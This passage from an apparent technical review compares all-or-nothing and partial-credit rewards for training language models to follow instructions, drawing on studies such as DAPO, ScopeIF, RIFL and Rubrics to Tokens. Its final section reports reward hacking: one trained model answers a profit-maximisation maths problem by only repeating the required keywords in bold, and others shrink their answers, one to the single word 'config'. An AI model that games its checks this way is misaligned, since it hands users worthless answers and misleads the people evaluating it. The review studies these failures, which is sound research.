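| 0.9 | under 0.1% | almost never | almost never |
| 0.7 | 23% | 5% | almost never |
| 0.5 | 78% | 60% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 98% | 96% | 86% |

A reward that averages over the requirements also gives no signal when all the rollouts get the same score, but that is much rarer. At a pass rate of 0.5, all eight rollouts meet the same number of requirements in only about 0.02 percent of groups. Larger groups help the all-or-nothing reward when the requirements are moderately hard, but they require more computation. When the requirements are very hard, even a group of 64 rollouts usually contains no success.

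Real instructions can also be so hard that a model fails every attempt. While preparing data for IFDecorator, Guo and colleagues rewrote about 21,000 instructions over five rounds to make them harder and had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answer each one eight times. This left 7,324 instructions of suitable difficulty and 10,772 on which every response had failed. Developers have tried several ways to avoid using computation on such instructions or to get some signal from them.

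### Filtering by difficulty

Guo and colleagues kept only instructions on which one to four of the eight responses passed. If an instruction was too easy, a model added constraints to it. If no response passed, the process started again from the original instruction, since the rewrite might have been too hard or contained a contradiction. After also removing maths, coding and reasoning tasks, which their verifiers could not judge well, they had 3,625 training instructions.

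Training on these raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 72.64 to 83.73 percent on IFEval, counting only responses that met every constraint. Without the difficulty filter, the score reached 79.11, so the filter accounted for 4.62 of the 11.09 points gained. The filter made little difference to the average over 12 tests of general ability, which was 67.18 with it and 66.51 without it. This fits the arithmetic, since impossible instructions waste training steps but don't push the policy in a wrong direction.

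Filtering by the number of constraints would have taken less compute, but Guo and colleagues found that many instructions with few constraints were hard and many with several were easy. Difficulty also depends on the model. They measured pass rates with a 32-billion-parameter model and then trained a 7-billion-parameter one, and some of the selected instructions were presumably still too hard for the smaller model. They attribute the larger model's strong results partly to training it on instructions matched to its ability. That model reached the highest score, 87.43, but it also started higher and gained less than the smaller one, so the comparison is weak evidence that matching helps.

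### Dropping uninformative groups

A filter applied before training goes out of date as the policy improves. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes an open training system for mathematical reasoning that filters during training instead. The system samples a group of 16 responses for each problem and discards the group if all of them are right or all are wrong. It continues with new problems until the batch is full, so every problem in the batch contributes to the update. The report focuses mainly on groups in which every response is right, because these become more common as training proceeds.

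*DAPO* added its techniques to GRPO one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The first four raised accuracy from 30 to 42 percent. This filter, called dynamic sampling, was added last and raised it to 50 percent, the largest single gain in the sequence. It might have added more or less without the other techniques. The experiment did not involve following constraints.

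Dynamic sampling has not helped in every experiment. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that accuracy peaked around step 75, and from then on training with dynamic sampling did worse than training without it. It also took more computation, because the program generated responses and then discarded them. The extra computation grows quickly as tasks get harder. In the example with five requirements, each met with probability 0.5, the program would have to sample about 4.5 groups to get one usable group, and about 52 if the probability were 0.3.

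Dynamic sampling also doesn't help the model learn from hard prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that a fixed group size makes the program discard most of them, which biases training towards problems of medium difficulty. It instead draws more responses for harder prompts. If one response in 32 succeeds on average, 73 responses give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but increases the advantage of correct responses on prompts where they are rare. This strengthens the effect of rare successes, but a group with no correct responses still has no advantage to increase.

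### Adding constraints one at a time

Another option is to make the hard instruction easier. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He et al., 2025) turns an instruction with five constraints into five instructions. The first has only the first constraint, the second has the first two, and so on. For the war summary, the policy would practise writing three paragraphs, then three paragraphs of under 40 words, and finally three such paragraphs with one "therefore". From 3,000 starting instructions, this produced 2,619 to 2,806 instructions at each of the five levels.

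The shorter versions would produce many more successes under an all-or-nothing reward. If the policy meets each constraint half the time, the chance that a group of eight contains no success is 0.4 percent with one constraint, 10 percent with two, 34 percent with three, 60 percent with four and 78 percent with five. Learning on the first levels then raises the policy's chance of success on the last.

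Ren and colleagues did not test this with an all-or-nothing reward, however; they averaged the reward over the constraints. Even so, removing the shorter versions lowered a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's IFEval score from 71.7 to 67.7 and its FollowBench score from 49.1 to 45.5, and made rewards sparser during training. The shorter versions may also have helped by increasing the number and variety of training prompts. In a later paper with the same design, *Instructions are all you need* (2025), the full method added 21.6 points on IFEval for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.6 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. Weaker models should gain most from a denser signal, but the larger model also had less room to improve.

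Easier tasks help only if they exercise the right skill. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) prepared a model for a family of programming puzzles about finding a pattern in a sequence of colours. Practice on other pattern-matching puzzles led to near-complete mastery of the family, but practice on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers did not. Dropping constraints from an instruction avoids much of this problem, because the easier task is part of the harder one.

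### Credit for near misses

The reward can also distinguish between failures. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeIF*, measure how badly a response breaks each constraint. They divide the deviation from the permitted range by a typical size for that range, call the result v, and give a score of e^(−3v). If a constraint applies to several parts of the response, its score is the geometric mean of the scores for the parts. When a response meets m of n constraints and the ones it breaks have an average score of g, the reward is:

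R = (m + g) / n

In the earlier summary, the second paragraph has 46 words instead of 40. With the 40-word limit as the typical size, v is 0.15 and that paragraph scores 0.64. The other two paragraphs score 1, so the word limit scores 0.86 and the summary gets a reward of (2 + 0.86) / 3, or 0.95. If the second paragraph had 80 words, the reward would be 0.79. A reward equal to the share of constraints met gives both versions 0.67, and an all-or-nothing reward gives both 0.

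A broken constraint always scores below 1, so near misses can never add up to more than one more fully met constraint. With a simple average of the scores, a summary that narrowly broke all three constraints, scoring 0.9 on each, would earn 0.9 and beat one that met two and badly broke the third. Under Wen and colleagues' formula, the first earns 0.3 and the second at least 0.67.

The experiments compared three rewards by training two small models on the same 16,968 instructions, with the same judge and eight rollouts per instruction. The instructions contain 4.83 constraints on average, many of which apply to particular parts of a response, such as the last sentence of every paragraph.

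| Reward | Average of four benchmarks, Qwen3-4B | Average, Qwen3-8B | Every constraint met on their own test set, 4B | Every constraint met, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.6 | 42.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 47.3 | 49.4 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Share of constraints met | 50.0 | 53.3 | 12.8 | 17.7 |
| Share plus credit for near misses | 52.8 | 55.2 | 15.3 | 19.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward scored lowest even on the all-or-nothing metric, shown in the last two columns. Replacing the formula with a simple average of the graded scores reduced the benchmark averages from 52.8 to 51.6 and from 55.2 to 53.5, so the formula's protection for fully met constraints also helped. Ren and colleagues had found a similar but smaller effect. When their reward used 0-or-1 verdicts on soft constraints instead of estimated probabilities, the IFEval score fell from 71.7 to 69.9.

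Missing signal is a plausible reason for the order in the table. Wen and colleagues found that two rollouts in a group received identical rewards most often under the all-or-nothing reward, much less often when the reward was the share of constraints met, and much less often again under the graded reward. Scores were still rising when training ended, so the experiment shows which reward worked faster within a fixed budget but may not show which would eventually reach the highest score. The judge also made errors, which all-or-nothing scoring magnifies. Its verdicts agreed with human labels on 93.5 percent of individual constraints.

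### Starting with partial credit

If partial credit gives the stronger signal early in training and the all-or-nothing reward gives it late, a developer could start with partial credit and then switch. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Planner-R1* on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and assembles an itinerary. The itinerary must satisfy the user's conditions, such as travel dates, and common-sense ones, such as not taking two journeys at once.

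Zhu and colleagues' dense reward adds up the share of constraints met in each category, with bonuses for completing each category and for a full pass. A second reward keeps only the bonuses, and a third rewards only a full pass. A perfect plan gets the highest reward under all three. The staged version uses these rewards in that order. They trained every version for 500 steps and repeated each run five times.

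| Reward during training | Full passes, 8B model | Full passes, 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| Bonuses only | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| All-or-nothing | 0.0% | 44.3% |
| Staged: dense, bonuses, all-or-nothing | 27.1% | 47.0% |

Under the all-or-nothing reward, the 8-billion-parameter model collapsed in all five runs. It produced no valid plans at the start, so there was nothing to reinforce. Starting with dense rewards before switching to the all-or-nothing reward prevented the collapse, but using dense rewards throughout worked better. For the larger model, the differences between reward schemes were not statistically significant. Its initial pass rate was 0.6 percent, so if all queries were equally hard, about 5 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success. This was apparently enough for the all-or-nothing reward to work.

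The switch made a much bigger difference for Sun and colleagues. On their colour-pattern puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts at each problem. An all-or-nothing reward, which required a program to pass every test, produced no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first but stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01 percent of programs fully correct. After they switched to the all-or-nothing reward, the rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent. Each step covered 768 rollouts, so even a success rate of half a percent supplied about four successes per step. On a harder family of puzzles, rewarding the share of tests passed produced no full successes, and the model stayed at zero after the switch.

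An early phase of partial credit may add nothing when a model already succeeds reasonably often. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary programming problems. For the first 256 of 768 steps, they rewarded the share of tests each program passed, and after that they rewarded only fully correct programs. The final model solved 40.6 percent of test problems on the first attempt, the same as a model trained with the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

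This result arose because the partial scores were a poor guide to a correct program, not because they lacked variety. When Li and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed, 77.5 percent of the groups that produced any signal contained at least three different scores. But a crude shortcut can pass most tests without bringing the model closer to a correct program, while a nearly correct program with one small bug can fail most of them. In groups without a fully correct program, the updates from partly correct ones pointed in different directions and tended to cancel out. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a weak model's average score under a dense reward rose to about 0.6 while its rate of exact success stayed at 0 percent.

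Rewarding the share of constraints met may work better than rewarding the share of tests passed. A writer can usually shorten the second paragraph of a summary without changing the rest, but a program that passes nine tests out of ten may need a different algorithm to pass the last. This would be consistent with the better results from partial credit in Wen and colleagues' experiment, although no study here compares the two kinds of task directly.

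## Does all-or-nothing pay train better than partial credit?

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, partial credit trained two small models better than an all-or-nothing reward did, even when the models were scored only on full successes. Other groups have run similar tests, changing only the reward, and have more often found a modest advantage for the all-or-nothing reward. Part of the disagreement seems to come from differences in how often the models could meet every requirement before training. The accuracy of the judge and the way the requirements interact probably matter too.

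### RIFL's three rewards

He et al. compared three rewards in RIFL, their rubric-based pipeline, by training Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model from Meta. One reward gave credit only when a response met every criterion, another equaled the share of criteria met, and a third averaged the two. The table shows how often the resulting models met every criterion on AdvancedIF. The last column is the unweighted mean of the three categories.

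| Reward during training | Single prompts | Conversations | System prompts | Published average | Mean of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| Half and half | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 | 52.8 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 | 53.6 |

On average, the all-or-nothing reward beat partial credit by 4.5 points. He et al. conclude that a stricter reward gives the model a better incentive to satisfy the whole rubric, and the published averages rise with strictness. But the published average for the half-and-half reward, 55.7, doesn't match the category scores in its row. The same number appears there as the score for single prompts, so one of the two is probably a copying error, though it's unclear which. If the category scores are right, the half-and-half reward had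 the lowest average of the three, not the middle one.

The results also vary widely by category. Partial credit won by 8 points on conversations but lost by 16.6 on single prompts, where it left the model 10.9 points worse than before training. Rewarding a model for each criterion it meets should not make it so much worse at meeting criteria, so something else may have gone wrong in that run. Partial credit may have done too little to discourage attempts to mislead the judge. The training rubrics included two criteria against such attempts, and breaking either one lost the model the whole reward under the all-or-nothing rule but only a fraction under partial credit. He and colleagues give one score per category and no measure of variation between runs, so a second run might give quite different results.

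Missing signal doesn't explain the reversal either. It should hurt the all-or-nothing reward most where there are many criteria to meet, yet partial credit did better in the category with the fewest, an average of 6.1 per dialogue. That category also has the most dialogues, so weighting the categories by their number of dialogues cuts the all-or-nothing reward's lead from 4.5 points to 2.0.

He and colleagues mention that AdvancedIF also counts only full passes, which likely explains the result. They don't report what share of the criteria each of the three models met, so the model trained with partial credit may have met as many criteria overall and still scored lower.

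### What a fallible judge does to each reward

He and colleagues also suggest that partial credit was noisier because their judge sometimes misjudged individual criteria. But the all-or-nothing reward uses the same verdicts, and a single mistake can change the whole reward. If a judge is right 95 percent of the time on each of eight criteria, and its errors are independent, a perfect response earns the full reward only 66 percent of the time.

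In GRPO, a reward's effect depends on how it compares with the others in its group, so the next table compares a perfect response with a near miss that breaks one of the eight criteria. It gives the chance that each type of reward ranks the two correctly, with a good judge and with a poor one. The figures come from simple arithmetic, not published results.

| Judge's accuracy on each criterion | Reward | Perfect response scores higher | Tie | Near miss scores higher |
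|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | All-or-nothing | 64% | 35% | 1% |
| 95% | Share of criteria met | 72% | 22% | 5% |
| 80% | All-or-nothing | 16% | 80% | 3% |
| 80% | Share of criteria met | 53% | 23% | 24% |

So the suggestion is partly right. Partial credit puts the two responses in the wrong order more often, but the all-or-nothing reward more often gives them the same score. One way to weigh these faults is to divide the average gap between the two responses' rewards by the typical size of the random error. With the good judge, this ratio is 1.8 for the all-or-nothing reward and 1.5 for partial credit. With the poor judge, it is 0.4 and 0.5. By this measure, the all-or-nothing reward is slightly better when the judge is accurate and slightly worse when it is not.

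F1 scores don't translate directly into accuracy, but the RIFL judge's F1 of 0.728 probably puts it closer to the poor judge in the table. If so, noise in the verdicts is a doubtful explanation for why the all-or-nothing reward did better.

### How a partly right answer can stall learning

Partial credit can slow learning even when every verdict is correct. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove this for a simplified policy that faces a single prompt. The policy has a score for each possible response y. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities π(y), so raising one response's score makes all the others less probable. If r(y) is the reward and V is the policy's current average reward, the advantage is A(y) = r(y) − V. Training changes the score of y at the rate

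π(y) × A(y)

The factor π(y) appears because a response that the policy rarely gives has little effect on its average reward. So a common response with a modest advantage can gain probability faster than a rare response with a large one.

Shang and colleagues simulated this with five responses. The best had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8, and the other three had −1. In a second simulation, they lowered the mediocre response's reward to −1, which made the rule all-or-nothing. The table applies the formula to the start of training.

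| Response | Starting probability | Push with partial credit | Push under all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each of the three bad ones | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With partial credit, the mediocre response's score rises eight times as fast as the best one's, so the best response becomes less probable at first. In the simulation, the policy soon gave the mediocre response almost every time, and its average reward was close to 0.8. Learning then nearly stopped, because the mediocre response had almost no advantage over that average and every other response was too rare to have much effect. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the policy moved straight towards the best response. The stall lasted longer when the best response was rarer at the start, and it also occurred when Shang and colleagues replaced exact calculations with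 sampled responses.

Their main theorem concerns how long such a stall can last. Let p be the starting probability of the best response, and let T be the training time until the policy comes within a chosen margin of perfect performance. Then

partial credit: T ≥ c₁ × p^(−14/13)

all-or-nothing: T ≤ c₂ × p^(−1)

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend mainly on the rewards and the margin. As p shrinks, the bound for partial credit grows faster, so the extra delay can exceed any given length of time. The proof relies on several assumptions:

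- Each response has its own score, so a change to one score leaves the others as they were.
- Training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in infinitely small steps.
- There is one best response and one mediocre response, and all the others have the same reward, which is zero or less.
- The best response starts out very rare, and the bad responses together start with a small share of the probability, within set limits.

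These conditions are demanding. With rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, p must be below about 1 in 130,000, and the policy must give the mediocre response at least 95 percent of the time from the start. The two bounds are also close together, and the ratio between them grows tenfold only when p becomes 10¹³ times smaller. With the theorem's constants for these rewards, the lower bound for partial credit exceeds the upper bound for all-or-nothing only once p falls to around 10⁻⁶⁰. The simulated policy stalled at a p of 0.05, so the effect evidently occurs under much broader conditions than the proof covers.

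A more serious practical limitation is the exact gradient, which lets the policy learn from the best response however rare it is. GRPO learns only from responses it has sampled. If p is 1 in 130,000, only about one in 8,000 groups of 16 responses would contain a success, so an all-or-nothing reward would give almost no signal. The case against partial credit is therefore strongest when full successes are much rarer than partial ones but still common enough to appear in training.

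The effect of partial credit also depends on how closely the partly right response resembles the fully right one. Shang and colleagues extended their analysis to policies in which responses share features. If the two responses have similar features, making the partly right one more probable also raises the score of the fully right one, and partial credit may even be necessary for reaching it. If their features are opposed, the stall gets worse and can become permanent. A war summary with one overlong paragraph needs only a few cuts to become correct, so rewarding it is probably safe. A summary that meets the word limit because it leaves out half the causes may be harder to turn into a correct one.

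This helps reconcile the theorem with the simple calculation in the previous section, in which partial credit gave the stronger push early in training. A language model lies somewhere between the two setups. The calculation gave each requirement its own parameter, so progress on one could never hinder another, while the theorem gives each response its own score, so a partly right response always competes with the fully right one.

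### Two constraints at a time

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They added the same two IFBench constraints, such as a rule that the response must start with a verb, to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts, then repeated this with other pairs of constraints. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with 16 prompts per step and 96 rollouts per prompt.

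When the model started much better at one constraint than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the starting pass rates were similar, both rewards tended to work. Two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, showed the same pattern.

The theory suggests a likely mechanism. Most early responses that meet the easy constraint break the hard one, and partial credit makes such responses more common. Eventually, every response in a group may meet only the easy constraint. All 96 rollouts then earn 0.5, every advantage is zero, and partial credit gives no training signal, just as an all-or-nothing reward gives none on an impossible prompt.

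However, the all-or-nothing reward was unreliable. In the setting that Shang and colleagues use to show its advantage, it taught both constraints in roughly half the runs and neither in the rest, while partial credit taught the model one constraint. Results differed even between runs with the same random seed, because computations on graphics processors are not perfectly repeatable. When full successes are this rare, a few lucky samples early in training can decide the outcome.

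With some other pairs of constraints, the model also started out much better at one than at the other, but partial credit quickly taught it both. The all-or-nothing reward also succeeded with some of these pairs. It failed with others, often because the model almost never met both constraints at the start. Unequal starting rates are therefore a warning sign that partial credit may fail, but not a guarantee. Shang and colleagues tried many pairs and published those with typical behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how common each outcome is.

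The large groups also helped the all-or-nothing reward. If one response in 1,000 meets both constraints, about 9 percent of groups of 96 contain at least one success, compared with 0.8 percent of groups of eight.

### A comparison on three models

Using the same two constraints on every prompt makes the mechanism easy to see, but it is unlike most instruction-following training. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), by a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Alibaba and other institutions, reports a comparison on more varied instructions. The team trained three models on a mixed set of about 16,000 instructions, checking hard constraints with code and soft ones with a judge model. The table shows the main score on four benchmarks. MulDimIF, the only one not described earlier, covers several categories of constraint.

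| Model | Reward | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Before training | 83.4 | 31.0 | 56.1 | 44.3 | 53.7 |
| | Share of constraints met | 84.3 | 32.3 | 74.4 | 46.0 | 59.3 |
| | All-or-nothing | 83.0 | 33.0 | 74.3 | 47.3 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before training | 69.7 | 25.9 | 51.1 | 29.5 | 44.0 |
| | Share of constraints met | 78.6 | 28.2 | 66.7 | 30.9 | 51.1 |
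| | All-or-nothing | 79.7 | 32.0 | 69.4 | 32.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Before training | 70.6 | 21.8 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 40.3 |
| | Share of constraints met | 68.2 | 23.8 | 56.9 | 36.3 | 46.3 |
| | All-or-nothing | 76.2 | 24.2 | 66.8 | 35.3 | 50.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward leads in 9 of the 12 comparisons, but several of the gaps are tiny. On IFBench, for example, its lead with the Llama model is about one prompt. The gains are largest on MulDimIF, perhaps because part of the training data came from the same project.

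Unlike He and colleagues, the team also reports the share of individual constraints or criteria met, for every benchmark except MulDimIF. The all-or-nothing reward also leads in six of these nine comparisons, so its advantage here does not come only from training and testing with the same all-or-nothing rule.

*Rubrics to Tokens* attributes partial credit's weakness to ambiguity. A war summary with three paragraphs but no "therefore" can earn the same reward as one with four paragraphs and a "therefore", although they need different corrections. With the Llama model, training on partial credit became unstable, as the share of successful rollouts dropped sharply and the policy moved rapidly away from the original model. Ambiguous rewards could explain this, but so could a poorly chosen learning rate. Most of the all-or-nothing reward's lead with Llama comes from IFEval and MulDimIF, the two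 benchmarks where the paper links partial credit's poor scores to the instability.

The proposed remedy provides some further evidence that ambiguity was holding partial credit back. The team trained a second model to predict which tokens in a response were responsible for meeting or breaking each constraint. They used these predictions to adjust how each token was reinforced, while keeping one of the two rewards for the response as a whole. Scores rose under both rewards, and the all-or-nothing reward's lead in the four-benchmark average shrank from 2.2 to 0.5 points for the Qwen2.5 model and from 4.3 to 2.1 for the Llama model. The Llama run with partial credit also became stable. However, the extra signal may have helped for other reasons.

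These results seem to contradict those of Wen and colleagues, who found partial credit better on a model from the same Qwen3 family. A likely reason is that Wen and colleagues used harder instructions. Before training, their models met every constraint on only 5 to 7 percent of the instructions in their test set. The three models here started at 29 to 44 percent on AdvancedIF and at 70 percent or more on IFEval, so full successes were probably much more common in training too.

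### Multiplying instead of adding

A reward can be stricter than an average without being all-or-nothing. In *ShopSimulator*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to shop in a simulated Chinese online store built from real Taobao products. The model searches the catalogue, inspects products and buys one. A purchase fully succeeds if the product has the right category, attributes and options (such as colour and size) and is within the price limit. In some tasks, the model must also question a simulated customer or consider a customer profile.

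Wang and colleagues considered rewarding only full success but judged that this would make learning in stages difficult. They compared two other rewards instead. The loose one multiplies a category score by the share of all attributes, options and price conditions met, counted together. The strict one multiplies the category score by the share of attributes met, the share of options met, and a 0 or 1 for whether the price condition is met.

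Suppose a customer wants a jacket with four attributes and two options for up to 300 yuan. The model buys one within the price limit that has three of the attributes and one of the options. The loose reward is 5/7, or 0.71. The strict reward is 0.75 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.38, and an all-or-nothing reward would be 0. If the jacket cost more than 300 yuan, the loose reward would fall to 0.57 and the strict reward to 0. Despite its name, the strict reward gives partial credit unless the jacket meets none of the requirements in a category.

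The table shows how often each model made a fully successful purchase.

| Task | Before training | Loose reward | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 14.1% | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| Conversation | 6.5% | 18.6% | 22.3% |
| Single request with customer profile | 17.2% | 33.0% | 38.4% |
| Conversation with customer profile | 13.6% | 28.4% | 28.3% |

Wang and colleagues write that the strict reward did better in all four settings, but in the fourth the full success rates are practically equal. More tellingly, in every setting the models trained on the strict reward scored higher on the loose reward than the models trained to maximise it. In conversations without a profile, for instance, the model trained on the strict reward averaged 53.9 out of 100 on the loose reward, while the model trained on the loose reward averaged 49.6.

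Wang and colleagues suggest that multiplication directs the model's effort towards its weakest point. Raising the share of options met from 0.4 to 0.5 increases a product by 25 percent, while raising the share of attributes met from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by only 12.5 percent. The model was indeed weakest on options. In tasks with a single request and a profile, the strict reward raised its options score to 47.1, compared with 42.2 for the loose one. An all-or-nothing reward also concentrates effort on whatever is blocking success, but it treats all failures alike, whereas a product distinguishes between most of them. Wang and colleagues did not train a model on full success alone, so their experiment supports multiplying over adding but does not test the all-or-nothing rule.

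### When each rule does better

The "strict reward" test in the IFDecorator paper compares two ways of questioning a judge, so it is not evidence about whether to reward partial success.

The next table orders the direct comparisons by how often the model fully succeeded before training. All figures are full-success rates, in percent. The figures for *Rubrics to Tokens* are its AdvancedIF scores. Partial credit means the dense reward for Zhu and colleagues, and the share of constraints met for Wen and colleagues.

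| Experiment | Before training | Partial credit | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 8B model | 0 | 39.9 | 0.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 32B model | 0.6 | 42.3 | 44.3 |
| Wen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 5.2 | 12.8 | 10.5 |
| Wen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 7.2 | 17.7 | 14.2 |
| *Rubrics to Tokens*, Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| *Rubrics to Tokens*, Llama3.2-3B | 33.4 | 36.3 | 35.3 |
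| *Rubrics to Tokens*, Qwen3-4B | 44.3 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| He and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick | 51.4 | 53.6 | 58.1 |

Partial credit does better in three of the four comparisons with starting rates below 10 percent, and the all-or-nothing reward does better in three of the four with starting rates above 25 percent. The differences in the two exceptions are small, and the one for Zhu and colleagues' larger model was not statistically significant. But eight comparisons with different models, tasks and judges can establish only a rough tendency. The starting rates also come from test prompts, which may be easier or harder than the training prompts.

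Partial credit is the safer choice when the model almost never succeeds fully and the developer can run only small groups of rollouts. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains models to recover from failures while using software tools. Without a reward term for partial progress, all attempts at the same task would have received identical rewards on 38 percent of its training tasks. The paper caps that term at 0.3, which makes stopping halfway less rewarding. Partial credit also works better when a partly right response needs only small corrections, as with most word limits and formats. It is also preferable when the judge is unreliable.

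All-or-nothing rewards work better than partial credit once full successes appear regularly in training and the verifier is accurate. They are especially useful when one requirement is much harder than the others and the model could earn partial credit by meeting only the easy ones. They also suit tasks in which a high partial score is a poor guide to what a full solution looks like, as Li and colleagues found for code.

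A developer can check the most important of these conditions before training by sampling a few dozen responses to each prompt and counting the full successes. If one prompt has a success rate of 20 percent and another has no successes in 64 attempts, the two can use different rewards. Shang and colleagues suggest studying rewards that vary between prompts and during training. Such a reward could give partial credit on the second prompt until full successes appear.

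## What does the model give up to pass the checks, and is the pay rule to blame?

The experiments in the previous section counted how many requirements each model met. That count can rise while the answers get worse, as happened in several training runs where researchers also rated the answers. This may be because the checks leave out something the user wanted, such as a decent summary of the causes of the war, or because the rule for combining the checks pushes the model towards bad answers. Researchers would need to add checks to fix the first problem and change the rule to fix the second.

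### Constraints before the request

Suppose a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. A normal recipe repeats words like "the" and "add" many times, so the constraint makes it harder to write a good recipe. Pyatkin and colleagues, who use this example, found that many models prioritise the recipe, while models trained with IF-RLVR tend to prioritise the constraint.

Their most extreme case is the maths problem about flowers. A shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and every 1-yuan price cut sells 25 more pots a day. The user asks which cut gives the highest daily profit. The answer is 19.6 yuan, for a profit of 10,404 yuan. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, at least six highlighted passages, the word "interview" at least five times, and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained model's reply only repeats those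 five words in bold. Each repetition adds length, highlighting and keywords, so the reply passes every check without any calculation.

The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model changed overall. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares Tülu's answers to ordinary requests with a reference model's answers. The last three benchmarks test school maths, general knowledge and reasoning.

| Benchmark | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
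|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 68.7 | 68.9 |

Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm to other benchmarks as slight. That fits the last three rows, but the model lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval 2 score. Its maths score barely moved, so it could still solve problems like the one about flowers, but its answers to open-ended requests got worse. When GPT-4.1 rated responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts with the constraints removed, it also rated the original model's responses higher on both benchmarks.

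### Higher compliance, lower quality

Yoon and colleagues repeated this kind of training in five settings: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a reasoning mode, and the same Tülu model. They used 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each, and the reward was the share of constraints met. On IFBench, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 percent. Average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10, with a drop in all five settings.

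In the smallest model without reasoning, the average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Short responses satisfy many constraints more easily because they have fewer chances to break a rule about words. The original models had struggled most with word-level rules, such as a limit on how often any word may appear. Training improved compliance most on these rules, but it also lowered quality most on them. Pyatkin and colleagues' Tülu model also improved most on word-level constraints, from 7.0 to 48.1 percent.

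Part of this loss could be unavoidable, because a recipe without repeated words will be worse than an ordinary one even if an expert writes it. But quality also fell where the original response had already passed the constraint check, so the constraints cannot explain all of the loss.

| Constraint check before and after training | Average change in response quality |
|---|---|
| Failed before, passed after | −2.05 |
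| Passed both times | −1.26 |

One prompt in the second row asks what a Python function does and forbids using any word more than five times. The original model explained the function in a few sentences, passed the check and got a rating of 7. After training, the model replied only "config", which also passed but got a rating of 1. The model probably learned to be brief on hard prompts and became brief on easy ones too, since the same weights produce both kinds of reply.

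The judge that gives these ratings does not see the constraint, so the ratings could be biased against models that follow it. ComplexBench, another benchmark in the same study, avoids this problem by scoring whether an answer is useful and accurate separately from whether it has the required format and length. Across the five settings, the average usefulness score fell from 57.7 to 51.4, while the average format score rose from 53.4 to 56.0. Reasoning before answering seems to reduce the loss in usefulness, which was 7.7 points for Qwen3-4B without reasoning but only 0.7 with it.

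### Models already in use

The Allen Institute has released versions of its Olmo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues compared three such pairs. In each, the later version met more constraints on IFBench, but its answers were rated lower. Olmo 3's constraint reward was all-or-nothing, so the loss is not limited to partial credit. However, reinforcement learning also trained the models on maths, code and chat, any of which could have affected the ratings.

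Among leading commercial and open models, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. Every model that Yoon and colleagues tested both with and without a constraint answered well without one. Adding a constraint lowered the ratings, most of all for the most compliant models. This is weaker evidence than the training experiments, because models from different companies differ in many other ways and the judges again did not see the constraints.

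### What the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the loss with the two factors from Bayes' rule introduced earlier, p(c | y, x) for meeting the constraints and p(y | x) for answering the request naturally. The reward covers only the first, so training can lower the second by any amount to raise the first slightly. In the smallest model without reasoning, the average log-probability per token, estimated by the original model from the request alone, fell from −1.50 to −5.91. The typical token's probability fell from 22 percent to about 0.3 percent.

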